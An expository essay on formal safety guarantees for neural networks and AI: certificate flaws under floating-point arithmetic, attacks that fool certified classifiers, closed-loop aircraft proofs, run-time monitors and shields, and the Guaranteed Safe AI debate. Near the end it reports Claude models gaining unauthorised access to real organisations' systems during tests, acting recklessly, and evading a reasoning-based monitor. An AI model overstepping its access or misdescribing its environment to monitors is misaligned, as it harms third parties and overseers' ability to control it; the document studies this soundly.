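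These attacks require someone to design the weights. They matter to a company that accepts a network from an outside supplier because it comes with a proof, but much less to one that trained the network itself. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the difference. The type of certificate Murray studied compares two numbers for each competing class $j$:

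$$m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $m_j(x)$ is the winning class's lead over class $j$, $L_j$ is an upper bound on how fast that lead can change as the input changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of input change to guard against. If the lead is 2 and can change by at most 5 per unit of distance, no input change of size 0.3 can overturn it, since the lead can fall by at most $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$.

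Murray searched around every certified test image for three unaltered image classifiers and found no false certificate at the standard $\varepsilon$. There were false certificates for changes of roughly $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but these changes are far too small to matter. Murray then added a million to every unit in one layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but computer arithmetic leaves large rounding errors. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. In a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs, at least 7.9 per cent of the certificates were false.

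Murray's repair adds an allowance $d_j$ for rounding, so that a certificate requires $m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon + d_j$. In the example with a lead of 2, the certificate remains valid for any allowance below 0.5. The check takes milliseconds, and it rejected every certificate for which the search had found a counterexample. It also rejects some valid certificates, but this noticeably reduced the number of certified images for only one model, and measurements before deployment recovered most of that loss. The theory covers layered networks with units such as ReLU, but not those with smooth functions such as the sigmoid. Murray proved the theory in a proof checker, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified.

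Another option is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs. On average, 11 per cent of the answers were correct, 3 per cent were wrong, and the rest were inconclusive, so roughly one in five definite answers was wrong.

Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations in advance and having the verifier follow them exactly. This makes the bounds reliable, but changing the batch size or processor could invalidate the proof. They suspect that covering every possible order of operations is NP-hard.

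The 2026 competition had to set a rule for which counterexamples count as refutations. Ladner and colleagues accept a counterexample only if it works exactly in one fixed version of the software, and they acknowledge that borderline cases could turn out differently elsewhere.

### Changes outside the certified set

Within its range, a correct certificate is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks. Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had only withstood the attacks known at the time. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the limit. Ladner and colleagues report these figures for networks trained specifically to be certifiable:

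| Images | Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

For 66 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, the first network is right and no attacker who changes each pixel by at most 2 can make it wrong. Protection against larger changes greatly reduces accuracy. The proofs also take a lot of computing time. Across six such networks, the winning tool left 5 per cent of 60,000 questions unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

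An attacker can change an image by more than the certified limit. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) looked for large changes that people would hardly notice. Their Shadow Attack makes parts of an image smoothly lighter or darker while keeping its colours balanced. It also pushes the image far from the boundary between two labels, so that all very similar images get the same wrong label. The classifier then issues a certificate for the wrong answer. In one case, the classifier labelled a picture of a black swan as a hook.

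Ghiasi and colleagues tested the attack on randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and certifies a larger radius when more of the copies get the same label. The table gives the average certified radius.

| Images | Noise level | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
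| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

On CIFAR-10, the misclassified images looked safer than the natural ones. On ImageNet, this held only at the lowest noise level, although the researchers tried just ten wrong labels there to save computing time. They also attacked networks trained to resist changes of 8 out of 255 per pixel. About 33 per cent of the altered images were certified with a wrong label, compared with 28 or 29 per cent of natural images certified with the correct one.

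As Ghiasi and colleagues say, the certificates remain technically correct. A certificate guarantees that images close to a given one get the same label, but not that the label is right or that nobody has altered the image. An altered image outside the certified set is like an off-tree bet in poker, in that the real system allows it but the proof doesn't cover it. Certificates can also help an attacker, since they show how much an image must be altered before its label can change. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses this information to find smaller successful alterations 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks.

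The fix is to certify against more kinds of change, but each kind first needs a mathematical description. One competition benchmark covers a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 cases and refuted six, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a generative network to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 cases. Those results cover only the slants the generative network can produce, and neither benchmark covers changes in lighting.

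### The aircraft around the network

The ACAS Xu properties concern a single decision. In flight, the system decides again every second, and each turn changes the situation for the next decision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety proof must include how the aircraft move, which is called closed-loop verification.

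Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions under favourable assumptions:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the other one flies straight.
- It is enough to check once a second whether the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a collision.

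Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to check. They then divided the collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each. They computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this until no positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system isn't yet active.

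The search found collisions within a minute, and they still happened when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one, the network advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation would probably have missed many such cases. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none.

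Bak and Tran proved that the system was safe when the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. They again found a collision when the aircraft flew at 964 feet per second.

The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, so engineers would have to add the rounding to the aircraft's software and accept slightly worse advice. Given what Szász and colleagues found, the aircraft would also have to run the networks with the same arithmetic as the proof. The method only runs the networks, so it works for networks of any size and needs no bounds over the real numbers. But the number of grid points multiplies with each additional input, so the method is practical only for systems with few inputs.

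The assumptions are still far from real flight, though an onboard monitor can check some of them. An earlier method can allow for sensor errors, imprecise turns and slow pilots, but it took 227 processor-hours to analyse a simpler system with each aircraft at one fixed speed.

Cameras add another difficulty, because nobody can list every image that a camera might produce. For a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, researchers replaced the camera with a generative network that produces a picture from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine tools in the 2026 competition settled all 60 questions about the combined network. Their proofs cover every picture that the generative network can produce from the permitted inputs, but a real camera facing a low sun on a wet taxiway may record an image that the generative network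 can't produce.

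## Checking the model while the system runs

Nobody can list in advance every way a real car or aircraft will differ from its model, but onboard software can compare each new measurement with what the model allows and switch to a safer action when they disagree. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, showed how to derive such a check from a verified model and prove the check correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates why the check is needed with the example of a verified bouncing-ball model, which does not make any car safer if it is renamed "car".

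### A car with weak brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. Its speed is $v$ metres per second and the obstacle is $d$ metres away. At least every half second, a controller decides whether to keep the current speed or brake. The model assumes that braking reduces the speed by 8 metres per second every second, so the car needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop. The controller may keep its speed only if the car could still stop after another half second:

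$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{16} + \frac{v}{2}.$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), this distance is 35 metres. In the model, a car that follows the rule never hits the obstacle.

The simplest check would be whether $d$ is still positive, but that check fails only once the car has crashed. ModelPlex compares successive measurements instead. Suppose the readings change from $(d, v)$ to $(d', v')$ over a time $t$. If the car was braking and hasn't yet stopped, the model allows this change only if

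$$0 \le t \le 0.5, \qquad v' = v - 8t, \qquad d' = d - vt + 4t^2.$$

If the car kept its speed, then $v' = v$ and $d' = d - vt$, and the controller's rule must have held at the first reading.

Mitsch and Platzer derive such conditions by using a theorem prover to try to show that the model can get from an arbitrary first state to an arbitrary second one. This isn't true in general, and the conditions left unproved are the ones to check at run time. They are simple arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate them quickly. The program calculates with intervals, so a rounding error may cause a false alarm but can't make it miss a real violation.

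Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes slow a car by only 5 metres per second every second. The table compares two cars, both travelling at 20 metres per second, that start braking at different distances.

| | Brakes at 25 m | Brakes at 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction after 0.5 s | 16 m/s, 16 m left | 16 m/s, 71 m left |
| Measured after 0.5 s | 17.5 m/s, 15.6 m left | 17.5 m/s, 70.6 m left |
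| Distance now needed to stop | 30.6 m | 30.6 m |
| Result of full braking | Hits the obstacle at 12 m/s | Stops 40 m short |

The check fails after half a second in both cases. The second car has room to stop, but the first does not, although its controller obeyed the rule throughout. The weak brakes don't show in the measurements until the car uses them.

### The theorem and its conditions

Let $\alpha$ be one cycle of the model: a decision by the controller followed by up to half a second of motion. The proof made in advance shows that if the starting state satisfies a condition $\varphi$, every state that the model can reach by repeating $\alpha$ satisfies the safety property $\psi$. Let $\nu_0, \nu_1, \dots$ be the measured states, and let $\chi(\nu_{i-1}, \nu_i)$ mean that the check passes for two successive ones. Mitsch and Platzer's Theorem 1 then states:

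$$\nu_0 \models \varphi \;\text{ and }\; \chi(\nu_{i-1}, \nu_i) \text{ for all } i \le n \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \nu_n \models \psi,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". Each passed check shows that the model could have made the same step. Joined together, the steps form a run of the model, and every run of the model is safe. This is the matching of steps that a simulation relation requires, but the monitor establishes it only for the run in progress. It therefore needs no complete description of the real car.

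The theorem assumes the measurements are correct. If the car's software estimated the speed from the brake command instead of measuring it, the estimates would agree with the model however weak the brakes were. Sensors always have some error, so a check for exact equality would fail almost constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build a stated amount of sensor error and disturbance into the model before proving it safe.

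Theorem 1 covers the moments of measurement, but it doesn't guarantee that there is still time to act when a check fails. To guarantee that, Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which needs a limit on how far actual behavior can deviate from the model. Before each action, the monitor checks that even the worst deviation within this limit would leave the system in a safe state at the next measurement. Without such a limit, they say, a guarantee is impossible and the fallback is only a best effort.

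In the example, the engineers might assume the brakes always deliver at least 5. They must use this figure in the proof of the fallback too, because the fallback uses the same brakes. The stopping distance becomes $v^2/10$, and the controller has to start braking at 50 metres instead of 35. On ice, where the brakes might deliver only 3, the car would still crash.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank whose controller ran every two seconds. A check on the controller's decisions blocked an inflow that could have made the tank overflow. Later, a small extra inflow that was not in the model began, and a check on successive measurements detected it two seconds later. Checking only the controller would have missed it. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the water at a safe level.

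Later work has applied the method to real machines. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the executable program and tested the result on commodity robots. The proofs do not show that the physical model is faithful, so the monitors check that at run time. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses monitoring to extend proofs about an abstract model to the Autoware driving software. It covers both safety and reaching the next waypoint, and tests how much tolerance the monitor needs for real runs to pass.

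### Simplex and shields

Switching to a simpler controller is an older idea, which Lui Sha described in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one with a proof. A verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, and then checks that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead.

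Often no one can tell whether a command to a machine is correct, so Simplex checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller can still recover. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747. The gatekeeper proposal for AI systems relies on a similar switch. Simplex works only if faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller and the simple controller always runs in time. Mitsch and Platzer point out that Simplex systems also assume that the machine behaves as modelled, which ModelPlex checks.

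A shield does a similar job for a system that learns by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by solving a game between the learner and its environment, using an over-approximation of how the environment behaves. The shield blocks any action that would let the environment force a violation, and lets the learner choose among the rest.

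Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre tank with a valve that lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If a fault raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres would bring the level to 102 litres, and the tank would overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to work only where the abstraction is right, so they count any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the shield. Once the environment has visibly departed from the model, the shield therefore no longer has a basis for blocking any action.

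*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this dependence on a predefined model a fundamental limitation. In its driving simulator, a cautious model that matched reality most of the time was enough to enforce the safety rules, but such a model needs tuning for each application.

### Learning outside the verified model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines ModelPlex with reinforcement learning. While the measurements fit the model, the learner may choose only actions that the proof allows. When the measurements don't fit, it may choose any action, on the grounds that a wrong model gives no good reason to forbid one.

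The test used a simulated car that had to follow another without hitting it or losing it. In the disturbed version, there was a 5 per cent chance that the gap would suddenly shrink by two units. The table shows the results from 12,848 starting positions after 100,000 training steps.

| Simulation | Training | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With checks | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
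| As modelled | Without checks | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed | With checks | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed | Without checks | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The checks prevented nearly all the crashes, even in the disturbed simulation, where the safety theorem doesn't apply. But with the checks, the car lost the one ahead from 96 per cent of the starting positions, so it was safe mostly because it stayed too far back. Rewarding the learner for returning to situations that the model describes also reduced the number of crashes, from 41 to 34 at the highest level of disturbance.

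*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The learner takes only actions that are safe in every remaining candidate, and drops a candidate when a measurement contradicts it. If the true model is in the set, no measurement contradicts it, so every action the learner takes is safe in the true model.

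In the braking example, the candidates might be brakes that deliver 8 metres per second squared and brakes that deliver 5. The car must then brake at 50 metres when travelling at 20 metres per second. If it taps the brakes early and slows to 16 metres per second in half a second, that rules out the weaker candidate, and 35 metres is enough. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm can choose actions for the information they give, as long as they are safe in all the remaining candidates.

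In a cruise-control simulation where an unknown factor changed the effect of each acceleration command, the new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method had 204. The simulation satisfied the theorem's main assumption, realizability. If the brakes delivered 3, the first tap would rule out both candidate models. The algorithm as published would then allow every action, because with no models left, every action counts as safe. An engineer would have to add a fallback for that case.

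### Models that involve chance

Monitors for probabilistic models gather evidence over time, because two measurements can rarely contradict a probability as they can an equation of motion. For example, the model of the valve that really fails on 8 per cent of days might put the rate at 1 per cent. A monitor can keep a running score of how much better 8 per cent explains the record than 1 per cent does. It starts the score at 1, then multiplies it by 8 after each failure and by about 0.93 after each day without one. If the model is right, the chance that the score reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs. With the real valve, the score typically reaches 100 after about 47 days, by which time the valve has failed about four times.

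*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) develops a more general test, which scores a model's predictions as the system runs and needs no assumptions about the environment. ("Alignment" here means agreement between the model and the system.) A single model learned from data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm against it is unsurprising. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) therefore tests robust models, which allow a range of probabilities. An alarm then suggests that the true probabilities lie outside the range and that any worst-case guarantee computed from it no longer applies.

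Guarantees can also weaken with time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) gives a shield for systems that perceive their surroundings imperfectly. If its model of the perception errors is right, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\beta\gamma$ is the lower bound for a single step. If $\beta\gamma$ is 0.99, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 37 per cent over 100 steps and 0.004 per cent over 1,000. These are lower bounds, so the real system may do much better.

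Researchers have proposed run-time checks for language-model agents too. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses probabilistic prediction to act before a violation occurs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for layers whose guarantees hold only under stated assumptions. These agents have no equations of motion from which to derive a check, so the probabilities have to come largely from records of past behaviour. An agent may behave differently in a new kind of task.

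### What run-time checks miss

A monitor can check only the variables in its model. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car in the example, the speed and the distance to the obstacle still change as predicted. Every check therefore passes until the car hits the pedestrian. The theorem remains true because its safety property concerns only the obstacle.

A monitor can detect a cause that the model omits if the cause affects a variable the monitor measures. In the laser cutter, a monitor with a sensor on the lock would detect if a voltage dip released it, and could switch off the laser before anyone lifted the lid. A monitor cannot undo the leak of a secret, because the attacker already has the information by the time the monitor detects the leak.

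*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends giving each check a required response and a deadline for that response, because detecting a problem is useless once it is too late to intervene safely. It also lists ways monitors fail, such as outdated information, wrong thresholds and too many alerts.

Sometimes there is no safe response. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its fallback has to be another way of flying. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls a state "stuck" if it is not yet unsafe but the shield can find no safe action there. Its guarantee assumes that the system never enters a stuck state.

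Poker programs can recover from surprises much more easily than a car's controller can. Nested subgame solving can answer an off-tree bet because the program observes the bet exactly and the rules specify every legal move that can follow. If the car's controller measures 17.5 metres per second instead of the predicted 16, that shows only that its model is wrong. The cause could be a wet road, worn brake pads or a leaking brake line, and the brakes may behave differently in each case over the next second. More measurements would help identify the cause, but the car travels about 15 metres during that second, whereas a poker opponent waits while the program calculates. The program can also fold and lose only the chips it has already put in the pot.

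## The case for AI with quantitative safety guarantees

A car's controller does one job, and a few equations describe most of what it affects. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that do far more, including systems more capable than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the idea. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors. They argue that tests alone can't justify running a dangerous system. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, for example, despite months of detailed testing.

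### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee. A verifier shows that the system meets a specification of acceptable effects in a world model. The model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate it. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of worlds that the model allows, a typical guarantee has the form

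$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{harm}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}.$$

An ordinary proof of safety is the case where $\delta$ is zero. In one of the paper's examples, a machine makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecules to disease, and the AI system must show that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

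| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
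| 4 | Proven sound abstraction of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks recognising human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
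| 8 | | | The same, with a figure for what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Only the top three verifier levels give strong guarantees, and a high level in one column can't make up for a low one in another. For example, in one version of Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated game, the monsters never fired. A level 10 proof that an agent survives in that version would have been correct but worthless in the real game.

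### The stronger claim

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that provable safety is the only path to controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task. They reason that even the most intelligent system can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Where no proof of safety exists, they expect hostile AI systems to find and exploit the weakness.

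They would therefore build the checks into machines. A chip would run only programs that come with a proof that they comply with its rules, and drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without similar proofs. A terrorist group planning to release a virus would then face an obstacle at every stage, from designing it to spreading it. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

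If "controlled" means "guaranteed to stay under control", it is nearly true by definition that only a guarantee will do. The argument about proofs doesn't settle whether people could control AGI well enough without one. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is milder. It recommends a portfolio of methods, including tests, and mentions that guarantees might also come from extracting a readable policy from a neural network and proving it safe directly.

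Neither paper sets out its case as a list, but both rely on five premises:

1. People can build a world model that is accurate enough, or cautious enough, to cover what the AI system might cause.
2. They can specify harm in terms of that model.
3. AI systems can find the proofs or probability bounds at an acceptable cost.
4. The system that people deploy is the one they verified, and its surroundings are as the model assumes.
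5. Systems limited in this way are useful enough for people to adopt them.

### Modelling the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) mainly disputes the first premise. Dickson repeats Fetzer's point that proofs are about symbols, and also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. For example, predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years, starting from detailed data about the body's initial state. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

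Omohundro, answering Dickson online, points out that simulation is only one way to prove something about a system. A weight on a spring obeys $m\ddot{x} = -kx$. Its energy,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2,$$

never changes, and neither term can be negative, so $|x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$ at every future time. If the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is one joule, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from the centre. Nobody has to calculate where it is at any moment. But the proof assumes that nobody pushes the weight, and another participant doubted that minds built from neural networks have any such simple law. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but thought engineers could still constrain them and prove that they stay within the constraints.

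Dalrymple and colleagues don't rely on an accurate model of people either, because their world model can allow each person a set of behaviours and the verifier has to prove safety for all of them. This is sound, but it can be very restrictive. Suppose a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Someone standing a metre from the road could then be on it in a third of a second. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared can stop in that time only from about 2.7 metres per second (10 km/h) or less. Drivers go faster because they assume people mostly stay on the pavement, and a useful guarantee would have to assume something similar.

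Conversation is harder still, because a model that allows every possible reaction to a message will always allow a harmful one, so no message would pass. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, one commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another comment called it "risible" to claim that sound models could be precise enough to be useful. The defence presents the approach as meant for AI systems that are no longer safe to talk to directly. Omohundro would have such systems hand over code, designs or actions with proofs attached. That avoids modelling a conversation, but the designs still affect people.

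A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. This bound weakens as $n$ grows, like the guarantee of a shield with imperfect perception, so they suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Each deployment then has a small $n$, but after 100 renewals the total risk is as large as if the system had run for the same time without them, unless each renewal uses new evidence to reduce $\epsilon$. $\epsilon$ also has to be estimated from experience, because it can't be proved.

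Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious reply is that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would itself need reliable predictions, so if such systems are possible, good enough world models must be too. This doesn't follow, because a verifier has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works and can correct it along the way. The attacker's predictions might also exist only in a neural network's weights, in a form nobody can audit.

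Omohundro's best example is bridge-building, where a proof checker could certify that a design follows engineers' precise rules. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The example shows that models of the physical world can become highly trustworthy. But engineers had many failed bridges to learn from, whereas the proposal is meant to prevent failures that might happen only once.

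### Specifying harm

A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors against each other. One participant in the discussion with Omohundro contrasted this with proving that a program never triggers an unknown flaw in someone else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. The specification for the second proof would have to describe every way the rest of the world could break. Dickson gives misinformation as another example, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

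Defenders of these guarantees usually reply that the specification can be narrower. A commenter on Dickson's essay called its argument a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, not a proof that a sequence is harmless to every human body. A machine can check orders against a list of known pathogens without simulating the human body, but it will miss dangerous sequences that nobody has added to the list. The straw man charge is also only partly fair, because in the paper's worked example the AI system does have to limit the risk of harmful use for any sequence, and Dickson was responding to that.

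Dickson also wrote that most advocates expect a guaranteed failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can contain probabilities and that the approach doesn't depend on a rate of zero. The reply is accurate for the 2024 paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro's language is closer to what Dickson describes.

A specification can fail even when it looks reasonable, because an AI system may find an outcome that satisfies the wording but not the intention. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require that it be possible to satisfy a specification completely. For example, a system told to "keep the yearly chance of a flood below one in a million" has no reason to go further once it has done so, whereas "make floods as rare as possible" could justify ever more extreme measures. The requirement gives a system less reason to exploit a flawed specification, but it doesn't help when the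 writers forget something that could lead to harm, such as the rising moon in Smith's account of the missile alarm.

Proponents of quantitative guarantees also answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty of writing one isn't unique to theirs. That is true, but a numerical guarantee carries a particular danger because people may think it covers harms that the specification leaves out.

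### Finding the proofs

The third premise has gained the most support since 2023. Even Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proving theorems. In their exchange, Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI systems would prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026, which was, if anything, too cautious. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. General-purpose language models wrote programs with accepted proofs for 82 per cent of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

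Those proofs are about ordinary programs. Tegmark and Omohundro consider language models far too messy inside to verify easily, so they would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then have AI rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. Tegmark's talk describes what he calls a toy example, in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Nobody knows how much of a language model's ability such a translation could preserve.

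Another route is to search for a certificate, such as a function that assigns a number to every state of a power grid, below 1 for all starting states and above 1 for all dangerous ones. If no step ever increases this number, the grid can never reach a dangerous state. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current plan for ARIA's research programme, expects AI systems to learn such functions for systems controlled by neural networks. Checking a certificate should take far less computation than finding it.

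Dalrymple and colleagues also worry about the AI system that does the proving. They suggest training it only on mathematics and computer science and letting it act only on a theorem prover, so that it would know little about the outside world.

Cheaper proofs do little for the first two premises. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the real world lies outside the model or that the specification misses a real harm. Then

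$$\Pr(\text{real harm}) \le \delta + \eta.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million and $\eta$ is one in a hundred, a proof that reduced $\delta$ to zero would lower this limit by only about 0.01 per cent of its value. The benchmark illustrates this, because it supplied the specifications and the models only had to satisfy them. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to examine carefully.

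AI may help there too, for example by suggesting specifications or finding cases where two of them conflict. Omohundro also expects AI to translate textbooks and engineering manuals into formal models, though a faithful translation would reproduce any mistakes in the original. Dickson doubts that even AI at the level of human experts would transform modelling, since experts have already spent decades on it.

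### Matching the proof to the machine

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its software. Dickson points out that this guaranteed nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Dickson also asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that it is the machine described in the proof, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The user of an online chatbot can't even inspect the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that checks proofs itself and erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. That would help, but somebody would still have to establish that the hardware was built as specified. Ammann lists showing that a proof is about the system in question among the programme's open challenges.

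Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the world model during operation and keep a trustworthy backup system ready. The commenter who called the sound models risible thought monitoring was a good idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful to them because the guarantee applies only if the model matches the real system, and a monitor such as ModelPlex checks whether it does.

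Recent incidents at the AI company Anthropic show how an assumption about a system's surroundings can be false. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments online. No formal guarantee was in force, so the incidents didn't refute any proof, but they are evidence about the fourth premise because the tests relied on isolation that didn't exist. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

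The false assumption was also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic's first report, in July, found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Staff found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in a test of its own, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model there had internet access on purpose.)

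Isolation failed, and so did one type of new monitor that Anthropic later tested on the records. Anthropic found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The monitor missed the most serious case because it relied on the model's reasoning, which wrongly described the environment as a simulation. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

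A formal approach would not automatically have prevented the incidents, because a proof that assumed isolation would have been correct but irrelevant. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals excludes misconfiguration from the attacks its proofs are meant to stop, along with tricking staff, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The advantage of a formal approach is that isolation would have been a written assumption, which software could have tested before every run.

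### Whether anyone would use it

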